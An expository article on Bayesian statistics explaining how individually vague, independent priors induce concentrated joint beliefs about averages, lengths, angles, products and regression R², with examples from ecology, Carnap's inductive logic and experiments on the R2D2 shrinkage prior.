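# How individually vague priors become strong joint beliefs in high-dimensional Bayesian models

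## What is a vague prior, and how does a belief about parts become a belief about the whole?

Bayesian statistics uses probability to express how plausible the different values of an unknown quantity are. An analyst starts with a prior, the probability distribution that a model assigns to its unknowns before the analyst sees any data. The likelihood gives the probability of the observed data under each possible value of the unknowns. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total is one, produces the posterior, which describes what the analyst should believe after seeing the data.

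Suppose an ecologist wants to estimate θ, the share of forest plots in a region that a certain bird occupies. She has no idea what θ is, so her prior gives every value between 0 and 1 the same density. She visits ten plots at random and finds the bird on seven. For a given θ, the probability of that result is proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³, and because her prior is constant, the posterior has the same shape. Its mean is 2/3, a little closer to one half than the raw share of 7/10, and about 89% of its probability is on values above one half. If she had found the bird on 700 plots out of 1,000, the posterior would cluster around 0.7, and most other priors would have given nearly the same posterior.

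Examples like this one make the choice of prior look like a formality. According to Northrup and Gerber (2018), in *A comment on priors for Bayesian occupancy models*, ecologists almost always try to pick priors that have little or no influence on the result. Finding such a prior is harder than it sounds, partly because the term "uninformative prior" has several different meanings.

### Flat, improper, vague and weakly informative priors

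A flat prior, like the ecologist's, has constant density. On a bounded range it is a proper prior, meaning that its total probability is one. If the unknown can be any real number, a constant density has infinite total probability, and statisticians call the prior improper. Multiplying an improper prior by the likelihood can still yield a proper posterior, but nobody can draw values from the prior itself, so it can't be used to make predictions before the data arrive.

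A vague prior is any prior, whether flat or merely very spread out, that an analyst chooses in order to commit to little about one unknown. One example is a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 500. According to the manual for rstanarm, a package that fits regression models with the statistical software Stan, this distribution places only 38% of its probability between −250 and 250. An analyst who uses it for a regression coefficient (the number that multiplies one predictor) therefore treats the coefficient as more likely than not to be above 250 or below −250, which hardly anyone believes in an applied problem.

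A weakly informative prior makes absurd values improbable and leaves plausible ones open. *The prior can often only be understood in the context of the likelihood* (Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt, 2017) gives the example of a survey of about 3,000 people in which the proportion of daughters was 8 percentage points higher among the most attractive parents than among the rest, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Under a flat prior on the true difference, the posterior probability that attractive parents have a higher proportion of daughters is 99.2%. But the human sex ratio is very stable, and known differences between groups are mostly around half a point or less. With a weakly informative prior that has mean 0 and a standard deviation of half a point, the same data give an estimate of 0.2 points, give or take 0.5. The flat prior is the stronger assumption, since it treats enormous differences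 as no less likely than small ones. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt doubt that anyone can define "noninformative" rigorously, and they argue that an analyst can judge a prior's influence only together with the likelihood.

### Joint and marginal priors

Most models have many unknowns. The joint prior is the distribution over all of them together, including how they depend on one another. The marginal prior of a single unknown is the distribution that remains after averaging over the others.

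The marginals do not determine the joint prior. Suppose three analysts each give the same two unknowns normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first thinks the two are always equal, the second thinks they are independent, and the third thinks each is the negative of the other. The analysts agree on every statement about either unknown alone but disagree about the sum. The first gives it a standard deviation of 2, the second gives it 1.41, and the third is certain that it is zero.

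The second analyst has assumed independence, which means that the joint density is the product of the marginal densities:

π(θ₁, …, θ_d) = π₁(θ₁) × … × π_d(θ_d).

Learning the value of one unknown would then leave her opinion of the others unchanged. Independence is the usual default in software. For example, rstanarm gives regression coefficients independent normal priors unless the user specifies others. Independence is as definite a claim about the joint prior as the other two, though it is easy to mistake for the absence of an assumption.

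### Derived quantities and induced priors

People rarely fit a model for the sake of its raw unknowns. They want a total, an average, a difference between groups or a forecast. Any such quantity is a function g(θ) of the unknowns, a derived quantity (statisticians also say functional), and since the unknowns have a probability distribution, so does g(θ). This is its induced prior. For any set B of possible values,

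P(g(θ) ∈ B) = the joint prior probability of all θ for which g(θ) lies in B.

The induced prior is also called the implied prior or the pushforward of the joint prior. When the joint prior is proper, every derived quantity has an induced prior. When the joint prior is improper, the induced prior may not exist. For example, a flat prior over the whole plane gives infinite mass to every interval for the sum of the two coordinates. You can usually find the induced prior without mathematics by drawing values of θ from the joint prior, computing g for each draw and plotting the results. Prior predictive checks apply the same idea to simulated data.

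The essay *Non-flat implications of flat priors* uses an example from research on voter identification in Wisconsin. A county has 229,625 registered people who did not vote. An unknown fraction of them were eligible, and an unknown fraction of those would have voted without the identification rule. The number of prevented voters is 229,625 times the product of the two fractions. If each fraction has an independent flat prior between 0 and 1, the induced prior on that number is far from flat. About a third of the probability falls on totals below a tenth of the nonvoters, and 85% on totals below half of them. *Hidden Dangers of Specifying Noninformative Priors* (Seaman, Seaman and Stamey, 2012) warns that, more generally, diffuse priors on the components of a function can induce a highly informative prior on the function, which then influences the posterior in unintended ways.

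A prior that isn't flat isn't necessarily a problem, as the essay's second example shows. If the success rates in the two arms of an experiment have independent flat priors, the treatment effect, which is their difference, has a triangular prior that peaks at zero and puts three quarters of its probability between −0.5 and 0.5. This prior is sensible for a researcher who expects roughly the same from both arms, because she should find small effects more likely than huge ones, and it still leaves every effect of realistic size open. Since no prior can be flat for every derived quantity at once, flatness is the wrong test. It is more useful to call an induced prior informative when it is narrow relative to what the user would have accepted if shown it beforehand. This makes "informative" partly a matter of the user's judgement, which seems unavoidable because a narrow prior is only a mistake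 if the user didn't mean it.

### Hidden beliefs from a curved transformation

A prior can carry a hidden belief even when there is only one unknown. Models of yes-or-no outcomes usually work with the log-odds of a chance p, ln(p/(1 − p)), because log-odds can take any real value while p must stay between 0 and 1. A chance of 50% has log-odds of 0, 99% has 4.6, and 99.99% has 9.2. The relationship is strongly curved, so all log-odds above 4.6 correspond to chances between 99% and 100%.

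Now put a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 on the log-odds, which looks like a modest way of admitting ignorance. About 65% of its probability lies beyond ±4.6, and hence on chances below 1% or above 99%. Only about 17% is left for everything between 10% and 90%. Newman, Villa and King (2025), in *Logistic regression models*, give the general formula. If the log-odds has standard deviation σ, the induced density of p is

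π(p) = 1/(σ√(2π)) × exp(−[ln(p/(1 − p))]² / (2σ²)) × 1/(p(1 − p)).

The last factor comes from the curvature and grows without limit near 0 and 1. The exponential eventually outweighs it, but when σ is large, this happens only extremely close to the ends. The plotted curve is therefore low in the middle and high near both ends, and the more an analyst widens the prior to be cautious, the more probability gathers near 0 and 1. Newman and colleagues also show that a standard logistic distribution on the log-odds avoids this by making the prior on p exactly flat. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 1.8 comes close.

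The effect can persist after the model is fitted to data. Northrup and Gerber simulated surveys of a species that occupied 90% of sites, with a 20% chance of detection on each of ten visits. When the prior standard deviation exceeded 100, the posterior for occupancy had two peaks, one near the value that best fitted the data and another near 100%. Surveying more sites helped only for a narrow range of prior widths. In records of three bird species from 1,046 sites in Oregon, the estimates for gray jays and Steller's jays shifted with the width of the prior, while those for song sparrows did not. For gray jays, the widest prior changed whether the estimated effect of mature forest on where the birds live was clear. The damage therefore depends on the data set, but an analyst can detect it by plotting one curve and fix it by changing one prior.

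### Hidden beliefs from combining many unknowns

Suppose the ecologist studies 1,000 bird species instead of one, and gives the occupancy of each species its own independent flat prior between 0 and 1. No curved transformation is involved, and each prior on its own is as vague as before. But the induced prior on the average occupancy across all the species has mean 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.009, so she begins her study about 95% sure that the average lies between 48% and 52%. She would surely reject that belief if asked about it. The belief follows from the law of large numbers, which applies to independent draws from a prior just as it does to independent coin tosses. Changing the shape of the individual priors won't remove the problem, since any other independent priors on the 1,000 occupancies would also concentrate the average in a narrow range, perhaps around a different value.

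The statistician Stephen Senn makes the same point in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities* (2012). In his example, the true mean effects on blood pressure of all drugs, past, possible and future, follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 16 squared millimetres of mercury (mmHg²). This is a vague prior for any one drug, whose effect has a 16% chance of exceeding 4 mmHg. But if the distribution is taken as known for all drugs, it also fixes the share of drugs whose effects fall in any given range. Among 10,000 drugs drawn independently from it, the share above 4 mmHg is almost certain to lie between 15% and 17%. Senn observes that establishing such a figure empirically might take hundreds or thousands of true drug effects. He describes priors that are fairly uninformative about a parameter as "infinitely informative about themselves", and says that dealing with this requires a further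 level in the model. That level contains a hyperparameter, an unknown that sets the prior of other unknowns and so links them.

An analyst who gives each of many unknowns its own vague, independent prior can end up nearly certain about totals, averages, correlations and other quantities that combine them, without choosing or noticing that certainty. Concentration is this crowding of nearly all the prior probability into a narrow range of a derived quantity as the number of unknowns grows. *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models* (Ritov, Bickel and colleagues, 2012) traces it to the way people build priors for complicated models. A realistic joint prior is very hard to write down, so they assume a great deal of independence, and the supposedly vague prior shrinks into "a small corner of the parameter space". *To select or not to select* (Riha, Lindgren and colleagues, 2026)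 warns regression modellers that independence is not a safe default, because priors that look weak one at a time can be surprisingly informative jointly. Gelman and colleagues conclude that checking a prior parameter by parameter is not enough.

Curvature and combination can also occur in the same model. When a log-odds is the sum of many independent terms, its variance grows with the number of terms, and the curved conversion from log-odds to probability then turns that wide spread into probabilities near 0 or 1.

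Data can overcome a poor prior, as they did for the ecologist with 1,000 plots, and they usually do when the prior is a vague one on a single unknown. Linero (2021), in *In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior*, gives the extreme example of a normal prior with variance 10¹⁰⁰ on one mean. This prior is absurd as a belief about the size of the mean, yet a modest sample swamps it because it is nearly constant over the small range of values that the data support. A concentrated induced prior is far from constant over that range. If the truth lies outside the narrow region where the prior is concentrated, the prior density near the truth may be so low that no realistic sample makes up for it. Linero calls this prior dogmatism. A dogmatic prior is one so concentrated on some quantity that realistic amounts of data cannot overturn it.

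The number of unknowns can be infinite. A nonparametric prior is a prior over an infinite-dimensional object, such as a function or a probability distribution. A posterior is consistent if it closes in on the truth as data accumulate. Ritov and colleagues note that in smooth models with a small, fixed number of unknowns, different priors with continuous positive densities lead to the same answer in the long run, but that guarantee does not hold for nonparametric models in general.

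## Why do many vague beliefs add up to a strong one?

The ecologist who gave 1,000 bird species independent flat priors ended up nearly certain about their average because independent deviations mostly cancel. If d unknowns are independent and each has variance σ², their sum has variance dσ². Dividing the sum by d divides its variance by d², so

Var(average) = dσ²/d² = σ²/d.

A flat prior between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of √(1/12), or 0.289, and dividing that by √1,000 gives the ecologist's 0.009. The average can be far from 0.5 only if most of the unknowns deviate in the same direction, which is extremely unlikely if they are independent. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of this kind, shows that the probability of an average below 0.4 or above 0.6 is less than one in 200 million.

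The cancellation isn't special to averages. Let g be any function of d independent unknowns, and suppose that changing θᵢ alone can never move g by more than cᵢ. The Efron–Stein inequality, a general result in probability theory, then gives

Var(g) ≤ (c₁² + … + c_d²)/4.

For the average of d unknowns between 0 and 1, each cᵢ is 1/d, so the standard deviation is at most 1/(2√d), or 0.016 when d is 1,000. An analyst can expect a narrow induced prior whenever a quantity depends only slightly on each of many independent unknowns.

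The same calculation applies to any large group of unknowns that the analyst could name in advance. Suppose 500 of the ecologist's species live in forest and 500 in grassland. Before any fieldwork, she is 95% sure that the average occupancies of the two groups differ by less than 0.036. Ya'acov Ritov (2025) asks in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data* whether analysts are really committed to beliefs like this. Analysts usually assume independence because the unknowns seem similar and unrelated, but the first half of the list may still turn out to have a quite different mean from the second.

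Ritov also shows that these collective beliefs are sensitive to details nobody could get right. For a single pixel, no one has grounds for choosing between a normal prior with mean 0 and one with mean 0.002, if both have standard deviation 1. But when either prior is applied independently to every pixel of a 500 × 500 picture, the average of the 250,000 pixels has a standard deviation of 0.002, so the two induced priors on the average are one standard deviation apart. For a 2,000 × 2,000 picture they are four standard deviations apart, and someone using one prior would consider nearly impossible most of the averages that someone using the other expects.

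### Lengths

The squared norm of a vector of unknowns, θ₁² + … + θ_d², measures their overall size. If the unknowns are independent normals with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean d and variance 2d (Gao and You, 2026, *Variance or Standard Deviation?*). With 1,000 unknowns, the squared norm has mean 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 45. A geneticist who puts this prior on the effects of 1,000 genes has no opinion about the sign of any one effect, but she is 95% sure that the squared effects add up to between 912 and 1,088.

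The norm itself is then about 31.6 with a standard deviation of 0.7, so nearly all the prior probability lies in a thin spherical shell. Almost none lies near the centre, where every unknown is zero, even though the density is highest there. This is because probability is density times volume, and the volume available at distance r from the centre grows in proportion to r^(d−1). In 1,000 dimensions, doubling the distance multiplies that volume by 2⁹⁹⁹. The density falls as r increases, and the product of the two peaks sharply near √d.

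Even a flat density implies a strong belief about distance from the centre. Ritov considers points spread uniformly through a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions. The share of the volume within distance r of the centre is r¹⁰⁰, so 99% of the points lie within 0.045 of the surface. In a million random draws, the chance that any point falls within 0.8 of the centre is about 1 in 5,000.

### Angles

Suppose a model has two lists of unknowns, β₁, …, β_P and φ₁, …, φ_P. The cosine of the angle between them is

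cos(β, φ) = (β₁φ₁ + … + β_Pφ_P) / (‖β‖ ‖φ‖),

where ‖β‖ is the norm of β. A cosine of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction, −1 means that they point in opposite directions, and 0 means that they are at right angles, or orthogonal. If every entry is an independent standard normal, the numerator is a sum of P terms with mean 0 and variance 1, so its typical size is √P. Each norm is close to √P, so the denominator is close to P. The cosine is therefore of order √P/P = 1/√P.

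In three dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is uniform between −1 and 1, so the angle is highly uncertain. In 1,000 dimensions, the cosine has a standard deviation of 0.032, and the angle has a more than 95% chance of being between 86 and 94 degrees. This is an example of what Linero calls the orthogonality principle, which is that independent random directions with mean zero in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal unless the problem has special structure. He deliberately leaves "high-dimensional" and "nearly" vague. The principle also applies to functions, with the integral of their product replacing the sum in the dot product.

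Angles matter because the correlation between two lists is the cosine of the angle between them after subtracting each list's mean. Suppose the ecologist also doesn't know how easy each species is to detect, and gives each detection chance a flat prior, independent of the prior on occupancy. Together, these priors make her 95% sure that the correlation between occupancy and detectability across her 1,000 species lies between −0.06 and 0.06. But widespread birds may well be easier or harder to spot, and she never meant to rule that out. Linero uses the principle to explain why some models rule out appreciable selection bias, which arises when the chance of observing a value is related to the value itself.

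### Products

The estimate of prevented voters in Wisconsin multiplied two unknown fractions. Multiplying more of them has a much stronger effect. Suppose an engineer wants to estimate the probability that an accident gets past ten safeguards. This is the probability that the first safeguard fails, times the probability that the second fails given that the first has failed, and so on through all ten. He has no data, so he gives each of these ten probabilities an independent flat prior.

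Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If θ is uniform between 0 and 1, −ln θ has an exponential distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. The sum of ten such terms has mean 10 and standard deviation √10, or 3.2. The product has a median of about 0.00006, and the probability that it exceeds 0.1 is about 0.00015. The engineer chose uniform priors to express complete ignorance about every safeguard, but together they imply more than 99.98% confidence that the chance of an accident is below 10%.

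Unlike averages, products don't cluster around a single value. The engineer's 95% range for the product runs from about 0.00000004 to 0.008, more than five orders of magnitude. His prior leaves the order of magnitude fairly open but makes it almost certain that the product is tiny. The geometric mean, which is the dth root of the product, does cluster around one value, approaching 1/e, or about 0.37, as d grows.

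All four effects strengthen as the number of unknowns increases, though the product collapses much faster than the others narrow. In the cosine column, the number of unknowns is the length of each of the two lists.

| Number of unknowns | Average of uniforms: standard deviation | Length of a normal vector: standard deviation as a share of the mean | Cosine: standard deviation | Product of uniforms: median |
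|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 23% | 0.32 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 | 0.03 | 7% | 0.10 | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 2% | 0.03 | 7 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ |

### Treating every history as equally likely

Philosophers met an extreme form of the problem when they tried to work out what a person should expect before having any experience. If each of N events either happens or doesn't, there are 2^N complete histories. With no reason to favour any of them, it seems natural to give each the same probability, which makes the joint prior identical to that of N independent tosses of a fair coin. For 1,000 events, this prior puts more than 99.8% of its probability on histories in which between 45% and 55% of the events happen, because the vast majority of histories fall in that range.

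Giving every history equal probability also makes learning impossible. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, in *On Inductive Logic* (1945), considered 101 individuals and one property that each may have or lack. Suppose an observer has examined 100 of them and found that all have the property. Only two of the 2¹⁰¹ histories fit this evidence, one in which the last individual has the property and one in which it does not. These two histories were equally probable at the start and still are, so the probability that the last individual has the property is 1/2. It would also be 1/2 if 50 of the 100 had the property, or none. Carnap concluded that anyone who adopts this prior has resolved never to let past experience influence expectations, and he thought that Wittgenstein's definition of probability in the *Tractatus* amounted to the same thing.

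This prior is dogmatic in the strictest sense. If an observer sees the first 100 of 1,000 such events happen, she raises her estimate of the overall frequency from 50% to 55%, but only because she counts those 100 and still expects 450 of the other 900 to happen.

Carnap instead spread the probability equally over the possible counts, and then equally over the histories that share a count. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* has four individuals, and so 16 histories. One history has no individuals with the property, four have one, six have two, four have three, and one has all four. If each of these five counts gets a probability of 1/5, the single history in which all four individuals have the property gets the whole 1/5, while each history with exactly three gets 1/20. Someone who has seen three individuals with the property should then give the fourth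 a chance of (1/5)/(1/5 + 1/20), or 4/5, of having it too. If all 16 histories were equally probable, that chance would be 1/2.

Giving every count the same probability, for every number of events, is equivalent to putting a uniform prior on an unknown frequency θ and treating the events as independent given θ. Ritov argues that Thomas Bayes started from the counts in his 1763 essay, assuming that every number of successes from 0 to n in n trials has probability 1/(n + 1), and that he preferred this assumption because it concerns events people can observe. After s successes in n trials, the probability of another is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is about 99% after a hundred successes in a row.

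A uniform prior on the frequency also favors some histories over others. For 1,000 events, it makes the history in which all of them happen about 10²⁹⁹ times as probable as any particular history in which exactly 500 happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap's choice of this prior carries a bias towards the "uniformity of the world". Past events are a guide to later ones only if the prior connects them, so learning from experience requires a bias of this kind rather than a flat prior over histories.

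*The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert, 2021) describes a closely related result in machine learning. A learning algorithm is given a function's outputs for some of a finite set of inputs and has to predict the outputs for the rest. If every possible function has the same prior probability, then all algorithms have the same expected error on the remaining inputs, for a broad range of ways of scoring errors. This happens for the reason Carnap found, which is that a uniform prior over functions makes the output at each input independent of all the others, so the known outputs carry no information about the rest.

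Wolpert warns against reading this as a proof that learning is impossible, or as a claim that the uniform prior is correct. He draws his main message from a further theorem, which averages over all priors instead of all functions. If one algorithm does better than another under some set of priors, it must do correspondingly worse under the rest. Anyone who prefers one algorithm therefore has to say which non-uniform prior justifies the preference, not just that the real world is not uniform.

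He also objects to the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's proposal that a uniform prior on frequencies is the right one in general. Statistical physics gives equal probability to all the joint states of a system of particles, which is like giving equal probability to all histories, and its predictions have held up in thousands of experiments. For a very large number of magnetic spins that each point up or down, this makes it almost certain that close to half point up. The success of these predictions shows that a concentrated prior can be correct, but such a prior is only as good as the reasons for assuming independence. Physicists have strong evidence about how spins behave, while the person in Carnap's example has none about the property, so their success doesn't show that giving histories equal probability is a good way to express ignorance.

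### When concentration fails

The variance formula for averages requires each unknown to have a finite variance. The standard Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped, but its tails are so heavy that it has neither a variance nor a mean. Its characteristic function, a transform that determines the distribution, is exp(−|t|). For the average of d independent Cauchy unknowns, the transform is [exp(−|t|/d)]^d, which is again exp(−|t|). The average of 1,000 independent Cauchy unknowns therefore has the same distribution as one of them, with a 50% chance of lying between −1 and 1 and a 6% chance of lying beyond ±10.

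Cauchy draws don't cancel out when averaged because a single draw can be too large for the others to offset. The largest of 1,000 standard Cauchy draws is typically around 900 in absolute value, so it alone moves the average by about 0.9. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws is about 3.4 in absolute value and moves the average by about 0.003.

Heavy-tailed priors, however, weaken only the beliefs about the average and the norm, and leave strong beliefs about the median, proportions and angles. The median of 1,000 independent Cauchy unknowns still has a standard deviation of about 0.05. The share of them above 1 is still 25%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, just as the share of Senn's drugs above a given effect was fixed in advance. Two independent Cauchy vectors are still nearly orthogonal, because a few huge entries make up most of each vector's length, and these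 are rarely in the same positions in both.

Dependence can work better. If every pair of unknowns has the same correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/d].

As d grows, this variance approaches ρσ² instead of zero. With ρ = 0.1, the average of 1,000 uniform unknowns has a standard deviation of 0.092, which is ten times the value under independence and about what ten independent unknowns would give. Analysts usually create such a common correlation with a shared hyperparameter. For example, with a uniform prior on a frequency θ, θ is the hyperparameter and every pair of events has a correlation of 1/3.

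Dependence can greatly change the prior on a product. If the engineer thinks that all ten safeguards have the same unknown chance of failing, and gives it a flat prior, the probability that the product of the ten chances exceeds 0.1 rises from 0.00015 to 0.21, even though his prior for each safeguard alone has not changed.

Dependence stops the average from concentrating only if it reaches across the whole set of unknowns. Suppose the unknowns form a chain in which neighbours have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation is multiplied by 0.9 with each further step. The average of a thousand of them then varies about as much as the average of 53 independent ones, but it still concentrates as the chain gets longer.

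A common correlation also leaves the differences between group averages concentrated near zero. With ρ = 0.1, the ecologist is open-minded about the overall average but still 95% sure that forest and grassland species differ by less than 0.034 on average. Ritov finds the same when the analyst assumes only that the unknowns are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint prior. The averages of large groups must then be close to one another, even if their common value is uncertain.

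Concentration also fails when a few terms dominate. In a weighted average whose weights w₁, …, w_d add up to 1, the variance is σ²(w₁² + … + w_d²), so the average behaves as if it had 1/(w₁² + … + w_d²) equally weighted terms. If one species has half the weight and the other 999 share the rest, the average behaves as if it had about 4 terms. Its standard deviation is 0.144, and adding more species to the group of 999 will hardly reduce it. A particular quantity can therefore be much less concentrated than one would expect from the number of unknowns in the model.

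Angles behave in the same way when some directions account for more of the variation than others. Linero studies models with P measured variables whose variation comes almost entirely from L underlying factors, and finds that the relevant inner product is of order 1/√L instead of 1/√P. With 1,000 variables and five factors, 1/√L is about 0.45 and 1/√P is about 0.03.

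## What do independent weak priors on coefficients say about a model's predictions?

A linear regression predicts an outcome from d measured predictors. It multiplies each predictor by a coefficient and adds the results to get the signal, β₁x₁ + … + β_dx_d. The rest of the outcome is noise.

Suppose a researcher wants to predict students' exam grades. She rescales every predictor to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the predictors happen to be uncorrelated. She has no firm opinion about any coefficient, so she gives each one an independent normal prior with mean 0 and variance τ². Every predictor then adds τ² to the prior variance of the signal, for a total of dτ². If the noise has variance σ², the share of the variation in grades that the model explains is

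R² = signal variance / (signal variance + σ²).

Each new predictor raises the signal variance and leaves the noise unchanged, so the induced prior on R² moves towards 1 as d grows. The prior also narrows, because the signal variance given the coefficients is β₁² + … + β_d², which varies little relative to its mean when d is large. With τ = σ = 1, the induced prior is as follows.

| Predictors | Median R² | 95% range of R² | Probability that R² is below 0.5 |
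|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.45 to 0.93 | 0.04 |
| 15 | 0.93 | 0.86 to 0.96 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.94 to 0.98 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

With 30 predictors, the researcher is practically certain that her model explains more than 90% of the variation in grades, even if she added the last 25 only in case one mattered. Riha and colleagues point out that such a high R² is unrealistic in many applications. When they simulated data with a true R² of 0.2, the prior pulled the posterior for R² away from that value as the number of predictors rose.

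Correlation between the predictors does little to weaken the prior belief in a high R². If every pair of the 30 predictors has a correlation of 0.5, the signal variance is more spread out but still averages 30, and R² has about a 99% chance of exceeding 0.9. A wide prior on the noise variance can weaken the belief, but only if it gives substantial probability to noise as large as the signal. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) attributes the problem to the rapid growth of volume away from zero, so a joint prior on more coefficients needs a higher density near zero to keep most of its probability there.

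The number of unknowns can also grow without any new predictors. *Why won't you cheat with me?*, a blog post about priors that depend on a study's design, discusses a curve that changes by an independent normal step between consecutive time points. If an analyst switches from monthly to daily points but keeps the same prior on each step, the prior variance of the change over a year becomes about 30 times as large. To keep the same belief about the curve, the analyst has to divide the step variance by about 30.

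### Yes-or-no outcomes

Logistic regression uses the same weighted sum for the log-odds of a yes-or-no outcome. With standard normal priors on the coefficients of d standardised predictors, the log-odds have a standard deviation of √d. For three predictors this is 1.7, and the prior on the probability is almost flat. For 30 predictors it is 5.5, and 40% of the predicted probabilities are below 1% or above 99%. For 100 predictors it is 10, the same as in the earlier example of a single very wide prior, and 65% of the predicted probabilities are that extreme. A doctor who uses 100 measurements with this prior to predict which patients will return to hospital has assumed that most patients are either almost certain to return or almost certain not to.

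Each of the doctor's priors looks reasonable by itself. *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (2009) recommends giving low probability to changes of 10 in the log-odds, because a change of 5 already moves a probability from 50% to 99%. A standard normal prior easily satisfies this for any one predictor. But her joint prior gives a 48% chance that the log-odds of two randomly chosen patients differ by more than 10. Logistic regression also has no separate noise variance that could grow to offset a large signal.

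The simplest fix is to divide the prior variance by the number of coefficients. Newman and colleagues do this to keep the induced prior on the predicted probability close to flat. In simulations with an intercept and one slope, they compared this scaled prior, which was normal with standard deviation 1.28 on each coefficient, with a vague prior whose standard deviation was 1,000. With 15 observations, the mean squared error was about ten times smaller under the scaled prior, and the average slope estimate was 0.28, compared with 0.61 under the vague prior. In their largest samples, the two average slope estimates differed by 0.01.

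With many coefficients, this repair replaces one strong belief with another. If the grades researcher gives each of 1,000 coefficients a variance of 1/1,000, and the noise variance is 1, the signal variance is close to 1. She is then 95% sure that R² lies between 0.48 and 0.52. She no longer believes grades are almost perfectly predictable, but is now nearly certain that her predictors explain about half the variation.

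### Starting from the share explained

To leave R² open, an analyst can put a prior on R² directly and work back to the coefficients. Zhang, Reich and Bondell (2016), in *High Dimensional Linear Regression via the R2-D2 Shrinkage Prior*, introduced a prior of this kind. The version that Riha and colleagues use has four steps:

1. Draw R² from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. Their choice has mean 1/3 and puts 75% of its probability below 0.5 and 1% above 0.9.
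2. Convert R² into a total signal variance, τ² = σ²R²/(1 − R²).
3. Draw random shares φ₁, …, φ_d that add up to 1, using a Dirichlet distribution.
4. Give coefficient j a normal prior with mean 0 and variance τ²φⱼ.

Adding a predictor now divides the same total into more shares. The coefficients are no longer independent, because they share the hyperparameter R². Evidence that many of them are small lowers the estimate of R², and with it the expected size of the rest.

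According to *Generalized Decomposition Priors on R2* (2024), the Dirichlet distribution allows only negative dependence between the shares, so a larger share for one predictor always means smaller expected shares for the others. It therefore can't represent groups of predictors that tend to matter together. A more general way of dividing the total gave better predictions in that paper's simulations and real data sets.

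Riha and colleagues define a whole class of priors that behave well as a model grows. Let V_d be the prior variance of the signal in a model with d components. The sequence of priors is predictively consistent if

- V_d stays below some constant C for every d, and
- V_d converges to a finite limit as d increases.

Independent normal coefficients with a fixed variance fail because V_d = dτ² grows without bound. The R2D2 prior passes as long as the beta distribution doesn't put too much probability near R² = 1. With the settings above, the expected signal variance equals σ² for any number of predictors.

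The definition applies to the signal rather than the outcome because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is bounded under any prior. Riha and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement, that the changes in the signal's distribution from each model to the next have a finite sum. Independent normal priors meet this requirement. Going from 29 predictors to 30 raises the signal variance by only 3.4%, so an analyst who compares each model with the previous one will hardly notice a change.

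A predictively consistent prior can still confine R² to a narrow range. For example, a prior with variance 1/d on each coefficient satisfies both conditions but concentrates R² near one half. The definition limits the variance of the signal averaged over the whole prior, but it doesn't require the prior on R² to be spread out.

### What happened in the experiments

Riha and colleagues compared the R2D2 prior with independent standard normal priors in simulations. They scored each fitted model by the log of the probability density it gave to 2,000 new observations, and rescaled the scores so that a difference of more than 4 counts as substantial.

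The linear regressions used 100 training observations from a model with 30 relevant predictors, a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of predictors and a true R² of 0.5. As the researchers added predictors, test performance held up under R2D2 but fell under independent normals. Logistic regressions of the same size gave a similar result. In those regressions, the gap between the priors narrowed as the true R² rose from 0 to 0.8, because independent normals imply a high R², which was then closer to the truth.

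Another experiment had 50 predictors, of which only 15 mattered. A forward search added predictors one at a time, choosing each by its estimated predictive score. R2D2 did better on average at every model size from five predictors up, with either 100 or 200 observations. With R2D2, including all 50 predictors did not reduce accuracy.

The last of the prediction experiments fitted curves to data resembling yearly counts of drownings, with the year rescaled to run from −3 to 3. Ordinary polynomials with independent standard normal coefficients did badly at high degrees. At the edge of the data, the prior standard deviation is 258 for a polynomial of degree 5 and more than a billion for one of degree 19. An approximate Gaussian process remained stable as its flexibility grew. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions under which the values at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution.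 The approximation also used independent standard normal coefficients, but it multiplied them by weights that shrink fast enough to keep the total variance finite. Independent coefficients therefore cause the problem only when their combined contribution to the predictions keeps growing as terms are added.

Independent normal priors did about as well as R2D2 in some settings. One was linear regression with 30 uncorrelated predictors and a true R² of 0.5 or 0.8. Another was a version of the forward search with 200 observations and 50 uncorrelated, equally weak predictors, where the two were close for large models.

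The comparison also put independent priors at a disadvantage. For 30 predictors to explain half the variation when the noise has variance 1, typical coefficients must be about 0.18 or smaller, far below the prior standard deviation of 1. Riha and colleagues did not test normal priors scaled to the number of predictors, and they expect some alternatives to fall between the two priors they compared. Their experiments show that a standard normal prior on every coefficient is a poor default for large models, but they do not establish how much of R2D2's advantage comes from letting R² vary rather than from better-sized coefficients.

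### When dropping predictors helps

Textbooks often recommend smaller models to avoid overfitting, but Riha and colleagues argue that when a smaller model predicts better, the reason can be a bad joint prior. In their simulations, performance fell as predictors were added under independent normal priors, while the same data supported the large model under the R2D2 prior. Someone who used only the independent normals might have concluded that the data could not support a large model.

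Removing a predictor is equivalent to fixing its coefficient at zero. Under independent normal priors, this reduces the prior variance of the signal by τ², so selection partly corrects the joint prior. The correction is crude because each coefficient either keeps its original weak prior or is set to exactly zero.

A smaller model can still be preferable for other reasons. In a simulation with one predictor and 100 observations, leaving the predictor out gave slightly better predictions when its true effect was close to zero, because estimating the effect added more error than ignoring it. Riha and colleagues also accept cost and ease of explanation as good reasons for a smaller model. If selecting variables improves predictions, the joint prior is therefore worth checking, but the improvement doesn't prove that the prior is wrong.

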